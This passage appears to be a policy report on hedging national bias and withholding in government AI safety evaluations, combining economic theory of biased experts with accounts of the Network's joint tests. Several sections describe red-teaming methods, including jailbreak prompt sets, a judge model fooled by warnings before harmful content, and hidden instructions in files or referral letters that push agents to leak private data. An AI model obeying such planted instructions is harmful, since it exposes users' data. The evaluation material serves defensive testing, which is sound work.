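# Hedging national bias in AI evaluations through multi-source reliance and joint testing

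## Why states that rely on foreign AI evaluators want a hedge

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what harm it could cause and how well its safeguards hold. The usual methods include red-teaming (testers attack a model to make it misbehave), benchmarking (testers score the model on a fixed set of tasks) and risk assessment for a single field, such as medicine (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

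An evaluator usually begins by choosing a model and a risk, writing or borrowing tasks related to that risk, and setting the model up with instructions, software tools and an allowance of computing power. Evaluators call this setup elicitation because it is meant to bring out abilities that a careless setup would hide. The evaluator then runs the tasks, scores the results and writes a report explaining what the scores mean.

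In this report, an institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023. It tests leading models before public release, works with developers to make them safer, and informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments about risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

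### Why most states depend on a few institutes

Testing at this level takes skilled staff, computing power and access to the models, and few states have all of them. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. By contrast, Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Kenya has an institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of computing power dedicated to it.

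A government can buy staff and machines, at least slowly, but access to models is harder to get. Developers voluntarily grant pre-deployment access, which lets an evaluator test a model before its release, while there is still time to fix any problems. Even the UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The US government also relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The cybersecurity tests whose details it settled in August 2026 are voluntary, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a document from the White House and some of the leading AI companies, is also voluntary (reviewed in Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an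 Innovative Solution*).

A small state presumably has less to offer a developer than Britain or the United States does. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, no team documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one, so their evidence came after the decision to release. Open-weight models are a partial exception because anyone can download their parameters and test them without permission, but the testing still takes staff and computers.

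A ministry that wants to know whether an advanced model is safe will often read a foreign institute's report. A state that bases its decisions on such reports is a relying state.

Some of the institutes work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the Network planned research, common testing practices (possibly including joint exercises), shared ways of interpreting tests, and help for countries at all levels of development. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK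 government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a refocus on the science of measurement. The Network has since completed its first best-practice document.

The Network is a forum, though, and its founding text gives it no power to make a member test a particular model or share a result. All four plans in the mission statement include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

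### Home-state bias

In a hypothetical case, a country of five million people has no AI evaluation institute, and its health ministry is deciding whether hospitals may use a foreign model that summarises patient records and suggests drug doses. The institute of the developer's home country did the only thorough evaluation and reported no serious risk. The ministry must judge how far to trust that finding.

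One worry is home-state bias, where an institute favours its own country's firms or policy in what it tests, how hard it tests or how it interprets the results. Discussions of independent testing usually focus on a different worry. Adan and colleagues define independence as freedom from undue influence by the developers and by whoever supplies the testing infrastructure. An institute could meet that standard and still favour the government that funds it.

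The choice of models and risks can bias an evaluation before any test runs, even if nobody falsifies a number. The US centre's mandate is a fairly open example. Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems as one task, but mentions backdoors and "malign foreign influence" only in connection with adversaries' systems. That focus is reasonable for an American security body, but to a hospital in a third country the American model is also foreign, and that country's ministry would want both searched. The page's examples of risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are of little help to a ministry worried about wrong drug doses in its own language.

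Bias would probably be hardest to notice in elicitation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* illustrates how much results can depend on it. The testers gave models different allowances of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, on the same set of narrow hacking tasks. They then estimated the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. On a longer exercise, a simulated network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

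Whether models can submit answers repeatedly is another such setting. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that allowing this raised performance on all five benchmarks in its main suite.

A weak set-up makes a model look safe on tests for dangerous skills and poor on tests of usefulness. An institute that favoured a domestic firm could therefore test that firm's model hard for usefulness and lightly for dangerous skills, while reporting every score correctly. It might do this unintentionally, for example because its staff know the domestic firm's model better and can call the engineers. The ministry may have less to fear on purely medical questions, because AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual allowance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. But a hospital also has a computer network to protect, and the allowance matters a great deal on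 hacking tasks.

Evaluators can also word the same result differently. Suppose the model suggests an unsafe dose in 3 of 100 test cases. One institute might write that it performs reliably under a clinician's supervision, and another that it is unsuitable for unsupervised use. Both descriptions fit the result, but the minister will probably remember the description and forget the number. The Network's members agree in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluators should make headline findings easy for non-specialists to understand, and should state uncertainties explicitly when they use results to support claims about real-world impacts. This is good advice, but it also makes readers depend more on how the evaluator words the headline finding.

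A statement by the US centre may give states that rely on foreign evaluators cause for suspicion. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (13 February 2026), the centre promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and described its participation as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The statement also credits the centre with founding the Network, whereas the 2024 mission statement says all ten members launched it together.

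An innocent reading of the February statement is at least as natural. The sentence that promises advocacy also promises support for "gold-standard measurement science". Every public body serves its own country, and it can do so while measuring accurately. Accuracy may even be in the national interest, since a foreign ministry that once caught an institute favoring its home firms would stop accepting its reports, and those firms would lose a useful reference. The statement is evidence about motives, but someone would have to compare results to show that a measurement was biased.

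Reported moves to bring the centre closer to the White House make the innocent reading a little less convincing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. People who answer that directly to political leaders can still measure well, but they have more to lose from an awkward result.

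Britain has interests of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the UK institute to act as an honest broker, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They would also like it to help British testing firms win contracts. These are proposals, not descriptions of the institute's current work, but they show how easily one institute could be given both roles.

### Strategic withholding

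The health ministry's other worry is strategic withholding, in which a state holds something back from foreign partners to serve a national interest. The state can hold back a model, a finding, or the timing of either.

If a government keeps a model away from foreign testers, a ministry in another country has no second evaluation to consult. Something close to this happened in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their reviews.

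A government can also let others test freely but withhold its own findings. Suppose the home institute discovers that a hidden instruction in a referral letter can make the hospital model send patient records to a stranger. It tells only the developer and the government's security agencies, perhaps because the weakness might be useful for spying. The public report can then be accurate but omit the weakness that the ministry needed to know about.

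A warning that reaches the ministry three months after the hospitals have signed a contract is worth much less than one that arrives the week before they sign. Yet delay looks milder, and the institute can truthfully say that it shared everything.

A relying state cannot tell from outside whether an evaluator is withholding information for advantage or for good reasons, such as keeping details from attackers or preserving a test for later use. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours what it calls selective disclosure, in which evaluators state an evaluation's purpose and method clearly and withhold only sensitive details of that kind. An office may also stop publishing because it has too few people, and relying states then lose the same information as if it had been withheld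 on purpose. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the US centre as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Bias is easier for outsiders to detect than withholding. They can compare a biased report with another report or rerun the test, but they have nothing to compare when an institute keeps a finding private. Withholding can also create bias. If an institute publishes its criticisms of foreign models but keeps its criticisms of domestic ones private, its public record will be biased even if every report is accurate.

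### Four hedges

A state that cannot run its own tests has four main ways to protect itself. Multi-source reliance means basing a decision on evaluations by two or more institutes from different states. In a joint testing exercise, several institutes plan a test together and share the work of running, scoring and analysing it. Secondment places a state's official in a foreign institute for a fixed period, while the home state remains the employer. A state can also accept a result only if the institute has published its methodology.

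A hedge may reduce home-state bias but do little about strategic withholding, or the reverse, so each of these has to be judged on both. For instance, a published method lets an outsider spot a token allowance that is too small, but it doesn't reveal a test that the institute never disclosed. A state can also demand a published method and get no answer. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised the month before.

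No study has directly measured the effect of any of the four hedges. The indirect evidence comes from theoretical work on consulting biased experts, reports from the Network's joint exercises, cases in which institutes tested the same model separately, the British episode of September 2026, studies of published documents, staffing records, and the longer experience of other fields with national laboratories that other states do not fully trust. Adan and colleagues came closest to a direct study when they coded what each of the ten members did in the three joint exercises. They established a good deal about who designed the tests and who ran the models, but they did not set out to measure whether sharing the work made the results less biased or brought a withheld finding to light.

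## What theory predicts about consulting several biased experts

A ministry that reads several institutes' reports hopes that their errors will cancel out and that one institute will publish what another hides. Statisticians have worked out how far errors cancel, and economists when biased experts tell the truth. Their work was mostly about forecasters, lobbyists and drug companies, so applying the results to AI institutes takes some care.

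### Averaging honest reports

Suppose three honest institutes score the hospital model's safety from 0 to 100, and a single score typically misses the truth by 5 points (a standard deviation, s, of 5). If their errors are unrelated, scores that are too high tend to offset scores that are too low, so the average of the three typically misses by 5/√3, or about 2.9 points.

Institutes probably make some of the same mistakes, though. Statisticians measure this with the correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that move in perfect step. For n sources with the same s and the same r between every pair:

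variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The typical miss is the square root of this variance. With three institutes and r = 0.6, the variance is 25 × 2.2 / 3, or 18.3. The ministry's typical miss is therefore about 4.3 points, only slightly less than the 5 points it would have with one report.

Each institute's error can be split into a part that all the institutes share and a part of its own. With s = 5 and r = 0.6, the shared part has a variance of 15 and the institute's own part a variance of 10. Averaging n reports shrinks only the institutes' own parts, so the variance of the average error is 15 + 10/n. The typical miss therefore never falls below √15, about 3.9 points, however many institutes the ministry adds. With two institutes whose errors are unrelated, the typical miss is only 3.5 points.

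In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) express the same loss by converting dependent sources into a smaller number of independent ones. By the formula above, three institutes with r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 1.7.

So it matters a lot which institute the ministry adds. Suppose it already has two reports whose errors correlate at r = 0.6, and their average typically misses by 4.5 points. Adding a third institute whose errors are equally correlated with both reduces the typical miss to 4.3 points, while adding one whose errors are unrelated to theirs reduces it to 3.4.

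The formula covers only errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. If all three institutes also overrate the model by 4 points because they favour its developer, their average will be 4 points too high as well, and so would the average of thirty such institutes. Biases cancel only when they point in opposite directions, and they cancel fully only when they are equal in size. If one institute rates the model 4 points too high and another rates it 1 point too low, their average is still 1.5 points too high.

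*Combining Overlapping Information* treats experts' opinions as dependent because the experts share information. AI institutes' findings can become dependent in several ways. If the institutes run their tests with the same software, a scoring fault affects all of them. If they use the same benchmark and its questions have leaked into a model's training data, they all report an inflated score. They may also depend on the same developer for access and advice on setting up the model. If the developer gives them all a version with stricter safeguards than the one hospitals will use, they will all misjudge the hospital version.

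Allied governments that share intelligence and worry about the same adversaries may choose the same risks to test and interpret borderline results the same way. This is closer to a shared bias than to an error they have in common by chance, so averaging their results wouldn't reduce it.

### Experts who choose their words

The discussion so far has assumed that the institutes report what they find. But an institute that cares what the ministry decides might shade its report, and the ministry, knowing this, might discount what it reads. Economists study this as a game and look for an equilibrium, a pattern of reporting and responding that neither side would want to change on its own. They call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. A bare verdict of "no serious risk" is cheap talk to a ministry that has no testers to check it.

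In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved the standard result for a single expert, that a biased expert never reveals everything in equilibrium. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the home institute wants the ministry to act as if the risk were 10 points lower than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the ministry's decision and the one that side prefers.

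The institute cannot credibly report exact figures. If the ministry believed them, the institute would subtract 10 each time, and the ministry would learn to add 10 back. A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose "low" means a risk between 0 and 70 and "high" means a risk between 70 and 100, and the ministry acts on the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85. At a true risk of 70, the institute would like the ministry to act on 60, which is 25 points from either response. Below 70 it prefers to report "low" and above 70 it prefers "high", so it reports honestly. But the ministry learns only which range the risk falls in, and once the institute's bias reaches 25 points, even a report of "low" or "high" carries no information.

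In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) add a second expert, whom the decision maker consults after the first has spoken. They find that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even with opposite biases, one report from each doesn't reveal everything they know, but a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may.

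An allied institute with a milder bias might well correct a gross understatement of risk by the home institute. This is consistent with the result for like-biased experts, because the ministry could have had the same correction by consulting the ally alone. The home institute's report adds nothing, since neither institute has a motive to expose an understatement that suits them both. An institute that would like the risk to look higher does have that motive, and if even it concedes that the model is fairly safe, the ministry has a good reason to believe it.

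Whether the experts report in turn or simultaneously matters here. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) is best known for a result about several questions at once, but its 1999 draft also covers two experts who report simultaneously on a single question. Suppose two institutes both want the risk to look low, and the ministry always acts on the more alarming of their two figures. Neither gains by understating the risk, because the ministry would still act on the other's true figure, and neither wants to overstate it. Both therefore tell the truth, and the ministry gets full information even though the institutes have the same bias.

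The draft shows that this rule is fragile. If experts occasionally make honest mistakes, an alarming figure may be one of them, so the ministry can no longer sensibly act on the higher figure every time, and experts again gain from shading their reports a little. The rule also fails if the two experts agree beforehand to shade their reports together. Real institutes make mistakes, and allied ones talk to each other. Institutes also tend to publish at different times, so Krishna and Morgan's less hopeful result is probably the better guide.

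Opposed experts who report simultaneously are also less reliable than one might expect. Battaglini's condition for full honesty is that the sizes of their two biases total no more than 50 points on the scale from 0 to 100. Small errors undo this honest equilibrium too.

### Two questions instead of one

Most decisions involve more than one question. The 1999 draft opens with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter limits presented a great deal of evidence on health and almost none on jobs, while the car industry did the reverse. Although both sides were selective, Congress learned a good deal about health from the supporters and about jobs from the industry.

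Battaglini proved that with two questions and two experts, the decision maker can typically learn everything, however large the experts' biases are. The decision maker relies on each expert only for the question on which their interests agree. Suppose institute A wants the hospital model to look more useful than it is but has no stake in its safety score, while institute B wants the model to look less safe than it is but doesn't care how useful it seems. The ministry should then take the safety score from A and the usefulness score from B.

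The method also works when both institutes are biased on both questions. Suppose the model's true scores are 70 for usefulness and 40 for safety. Institute A adds 2 points to usefulness for every point it adds to safety, and reports 80 and 45. Institute B adds 1 point to usefulness for every point it subtracts from safety, and reports 76 and 34.

A's bias does not affect usefulness minus twice safety, because the two distortions cancel. A's scores give 80 − 2 × 45 = −10, and the true scores give 70 − 2 × 40 = −10. B's bias does not affect usefulness plus safety. B's scores give 76 + 34 = 110, and the true scores give 70 + 40 = 110. The ministry can solve these two equations to find the true usefulness, 70, and the true safety, 40.

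This arithmetic treats the biases as fixed habits, but Battaglini's proof covers experts who report strategically. Once B's report has settled one combination of the scores, A can move the ministry's decision only along a single line, and the best point for A on that line is the ministry's own preferred decision. So A has no reason to lie, and neither does B. This equilibrium survives small errors, unlike the rule of believing the more alarming figure. With the squared losses used above, it also survives secret agreements between the experts.

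For this method to work, the ministry must know the direction of each institute's bias, here "2 points of usefulness for every point of safety", and the two directions must differ. If both institutes push the scores along the same line, the two equations become one and the method fails. Two institutes that both want to promote their allies' AI industries might be in roughly that position.

Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, relax the first requirement. In their game, the decision maker knows only a range of possible directions for each bias, not its exact direction or size. Full honesty is still possible under some conditions.

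A more serious objection is that the experts' reports may combine into something that cannot be true. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate this with a policymaker who must divide a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst is biased towards education and a right-wing analyst towards the military. Battaglini's method would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. But the two figures might add up to more than the budget. The policymaker would then know that at least one analyst had lied, but not which, and would still have to divide the budget.

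Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no response to contradictory reports deters both analysts from lying, so full honesty is impossible. Evaluation scores have upper and lower limits too, so this case is the more relevant one for the ministry. Under mild conditions, two experts can still convey some information however biased they are, unless their biases point in exactly opposite directions, whereas a single expert with a large enough bias may convey none.

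A ministry can apply Battaglini by routinely asking what each institute has at stake on each question, and by giving an institute most weight where it has little to gain. I would not expect the ministry to solve equations with the institutes' scores.

### Forcing withheld findings out

Besides shading its reports, an institute can withhold a finding. Theory is more encouraging about withholding than about shading, at least if the institute cannot forge evidence. Economists call a report verifiable when the reader can check it, so its author can hide it but cannot falsify it.

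Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a well-informed, suspicious listener may not need competition to learn them.

Suppose an institute has graded a domestic model's risk from 1 (slight) to 5 (severe), with each grade equally likely, and wants the model to look safe. If the ministry read silence as an average grade of 3, an institute with a 1 or a 2 would publish to make the model look safer. Silence would then mean a 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so an institute with a 3 would publish as well. That would leave 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so an institute with a 4 would also publish. In the end only a 5 would stay hidden, and the ministry could infer it from the silence. Economists call this unravelling.

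For this to work, the ministry has to understand the institute's motives. A less sophisticated ministry can rely on a rival to the institute instead. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the condition from Milgrom and Roberts that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. A home institute that wants good news about the hospital model known and a rival that wants bad news known would together meet this condition, if both have tested the model.

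Unravelling stops when the ministry doesn't know whether there is anything to hide. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies experts who may have no finding and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose there is an even chance that the institute never graded the model. A reasonable ministry then treats silence as a risk of about 3.4, because the institute may have nothing to report. An institute with a 4 or a 5 therefore does better by staying quiet, and the ministry cannot tell these two worst grades from a test that never took place.

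If the ministry is 90% sure that the institute graded the model, it takes silence to mean a grade of about 4.3, so the institute prefers to publish a 4 and hides only a 5. A public list of the models an institute has tested would therefore be valuable even without results.

A relying state may also be unable to verify what it reads. If an institute reports a weakness but keeps the details secret for security reasons, the ministry is again relying on cheap talk. The same is true if the institute offers only a reassuring summary of a secret test.

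Both publishing and concealing a finding can hurt an institute, which further complicates the predictions. Publishing takes staff time and may annoy the developer the institute depends on for access, while concealment risks a scandal. Kartik and colleagues mention the carmaker Honda, which an American regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

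They found that adding an expert has opposite effects in the two cases. When concealment is costly, a newcomer makes the existing expert more open, because the expert gains less from hiding a finding if the newcomer's report is likely to correct the decision maker anyway. When publishing is costly, the same correction makes publishing less worthwhile, so the existing expert discloses less. This loss can outweigh what the newcomer contributes and leave the decision maker worse off, even if the newcomer has the opposite bias. If neither publishing nor hiding is costly, each expert discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone.

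Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, found that experts gather less information when they expect others to gather it, so a decision maker may prefer one biased expert to several. An institute might likewise leave a costly evaluation to a larger partner. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, conclude that a biased expert who must publish everything has no incentive to gather evidence, because on average the evidence will not move the reader in the expert's favour. Some freedom to conceal can therefore lead to more information in the end.

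These results are warnings about incentives and do not predict how any particular institute will behave. A government can order its institute to test a model whether or not the institute expects to like the findings.

### Why independent access matters

Rivals cannot expose each other's secrets if each can examine only its own side's products. Gentzkow and Kamenica show this with an example of two drug companies. Each company's drug works well for 20% of patients, and each company can either reveal who those patients are or reveal nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it will probably work for them.

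Each company sells to 25% of patients if neither reveals anything, and to 34% if both do. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%, because most of the revealing company's patients learn that its drug will not work for them. So both stay silent, although each would earn more if both revealed their information. If each company can also test the other's drug, however, each wants to reveal the weaknesses of its rival's product, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

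Their general result is that competition cannot leave the audience less informed than cooperation would if each party, acting alone, can produce any evidence that all the parties could produce together. They assume that producing evidence is free and that results are public, so the result does not cover secret findings. The condition fails if institutes can test only their own country's models, and a joint exercise may then give the ministry more information than separate reports would. If each institute can test every model, the condition holds, and an agreement between them on what to test and publish may leave the ministry less informed, but not more.

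Open-weight models come close to meeting Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition, but unreleased ones do not.

### When one gatekeeper can silence several institutes

Unequal access also affects the chance that a flaw is reported. Suppose the hospital model has a serious flaw, and each of k institutes fails to report it with probability q, because it either missed the flaw or chose not to publish. If the institutes are independent, the chance that none of them reports it is q^k, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − q^k. With q = 0.4 and three institutes, this is 1 − 0.064, or about 94%.

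Now add a gatekeeper that can cut off all of them at once, with probability g. It might be the developer, or a government that asks developers to keep new models from foreign testers, as the White House did in September 2026. A warning now needs the gatekeeper to leave the institutes alone, which has probability 1 − g, and at least one institute to speak:

chance of a warning = (1 − g)(1 − q^k)

With g = 0.3, the chance of a warning falls from 94% to 66%. A fourth institute raises it only to 68%, and no number of extra institutes can raise it above 70%. Putting one of the three outside the gatekeeper's control helps far more, raising the chance to about 84%, because that institute can still issue a warning when the gatekeeper silences the other two.

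| Arrangement (q = 0.4, g = 0.3) | Chance that the ministry hears of the flaw |
|---|---|
| Three institutes, no gatekeeper | 94% |
| Three institutes, all behind one gatekeeper | 66% |
| Four institutes, all behind one gatekeeper | 68% |
| Three institutes, one of them out of the gatekeeper's reach | 84% |

A gatekeeper also changes how much the ministry should infer from a lack of warnings. Suppose the ministry initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the flaw, and that institutes never raise false alarms. If three independent institutes publish no warning, the ministry's estimate should fall to about 1.6%. If all three are subject to the gatekeeper, it should fall only to about 8%, so a ministry that overlooked the gatekeeper would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

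Political leaders can also change a report instead of blocking it. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank either publishes its official report or, with some probability, publishes whatever its political leader wants, and readers cannot tell which has happened. If a reader starts at even odds and the official report is right three times in four, a favourable official report should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. If the leader dictates a favourable report 30% of the time, confidence should rise only to about 63%. For a relying state, this may be worse than receiving no report, because a reassuring report gives no obvious sign that information is missing.

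### Choosing which institutes to consult

For the hospital model, the ministry should look for an institute that has no reason to protect the developer, can access the model without the home government's permission, and publishes reports that the ministry can check or pay someone else to check. It may struggle to find one institute that meets all three criteria. An institute in a rival country probably has the most opposed interests, but the developer is unlikely to give it an unreleased model, and it may overstate risks as readily as the home institute understates them. A close ally's institute may have excellent access but the same blind spots as the home institute. The choice is easier if the model is open-weight, because the ministry can use a rival's tests and hire a university to repeat the most important ones.

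The theory does not give values for r, q or g, and nobody has measured them for AI institutes, so the values used here are only illustrations. The choice of values matters a great deal. With s = 5, for example, the average of three reports typically misses by 3.4 points if r is 0.2 and by 4.8 points if r is 0.9. The size and direction of each institute's bias are just as uncertain, and most results on cheap talk assume that the listener knows them. Comparing institutes' scores for the same models would be a start, although institutes may agree because they are all right or because they all made the same mistake.

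## What the joint testing exercises found and who ran them

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the Network published three exercises in which several institutes tested the same models. So far, these exercises are the closest thing to a measurement of how much honest institutes' results can differ. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test across borders and treated the models' scores as secondary.

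### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the UK institute, Singapore's institute and the US centre (then the US AI Safety Institute) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The exercise was a pilot to study the testing process, so the teams knowingly used some benchmarks that were too easy to distinguish between good models. Experts from the three teams met every week.

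The teams used two software packages to send each task to the model, collect the reply and score it. These were Inspect, which the UK institute developed, and Moonshot, Singapore's open-source toolkit. Running both helped them discuss how to make tests portable between the two.

One benchmark, GSM8K, is a set of school maths word problems. The US, UK and Singapore teams all showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes how the teams swapped code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes of the difference.

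One was parsing, where a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the program expects "42" and the model writes "42 apples", a right answer may count as wrong. The other was the limit on the model's reasoning tokens, since a low limit can cut the text off before the answer. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The teams deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark in which some questions have no answer in the passage and a model loses marks for inventing one. Answers are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the model gave was right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gave). The UK and Singapore teams used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning. The US team asked for reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time tuning them.

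| Institute | GSM8K at first (%) | GSM8K after joint debugging (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, reasoning, prescriptive instructions |

The UK and US teams reported margins of error of 0.6 points or less for these scores. Their scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed by 9.4 points, so the margins covered only a small part of the uncertainty on that benchmark.

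The US centre also ran a general-knowledge benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English. Members who discussed the result thought native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### How a national tilt could hide

The US centre gave an American model the highest score on both benchmarks, which might make a ministry suspicious. The write-up gives an innocent explanation for each large gap. But honest differences in method moved these scores by 5 to 10 points, so anyone comparing only the headline scores would miss a national bias of 3 points. Such a bias might also look like an honest difference in method, because extra hours spent tuning prompts for a domestic model can pass for thoroughness.

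With only one model, nobody can tell whether the US team would have worked as hard on a foreign one. A fairer check needs at least two models from different countries. In a made-up example, institute A scores its home model at 86 and a foreign model at 80, while institute B, with weaker prompts, scores the same two models at 77 and 74. A's higher scores may only reflect better prompting. But A's home model leads by 6 points in A's tests and by 3 in B's, and the extra 3 points could reflect A's bias toward its home model.

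This calculation assumes that better prompting helps both models equally, which often won't be true. An institute would need to test many models on many tasks before it could accuse anyone of bias. Still, the Network's next exercise had some of what such a test needs, because it included one French model and one American one.

### Two models in ten languages

Singapore's institute led the work, which tested two models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from the American company Google. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 English prompts in five harm categories: 251 for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards), 148 for privacy, and 100 each for violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property.

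The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Staff at the institutes then graded the responses in their own languages, and their judgments overrode the model's.

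On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but no language trailed English by more than about 10 to 15 points. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

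The judge model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. They disagreed most often when a response opened with a warning but still gave the harmful content, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one test, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what a usable sample needs. The judge passed this response, but the human grader failed it.

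An automated safety score could therefore be wrong by up to 15 points for a ministry whose patients speak Telugu, more than any gap between institutes in the pilot. This gives the Network a good case that pooling native speakers improves the tests.

The exercise did not use its two nationalities to test for bias. France's institute graded the French-language responses, some of which came from a model made by the French company Mistral. Comparing the graders' verdicts with the judge's for each model might have revealed any leniency toward Mistral, but Vij and colleagues label the models only A and B in the results, so outsiders cannot make that comparison. Anonymity probably made it easier for the institutes to publish frank findings, and it kept companies from advertising the scores. Most languages also had few graders, and Vij and colleagues recommend cross-checking and blind testing in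 future.

National context also affected the grading in a more innocent way. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer described anything wrong in Canada. The poem stays in copyright in Britain until the end of 2035, so a Canadian and a British grader could honestly give the same response opposite marks.

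The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, in which the UK institute used Inspect to run Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark that France had built for internal use. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on prompts before testing this time, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. That summary gives no scores from the strand.

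### Testing agents

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out actions with software tools. Nine members took part, not including the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

In the fraud and leakage strand, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests with a trap, such as emailing someone whose name matched two contacts.

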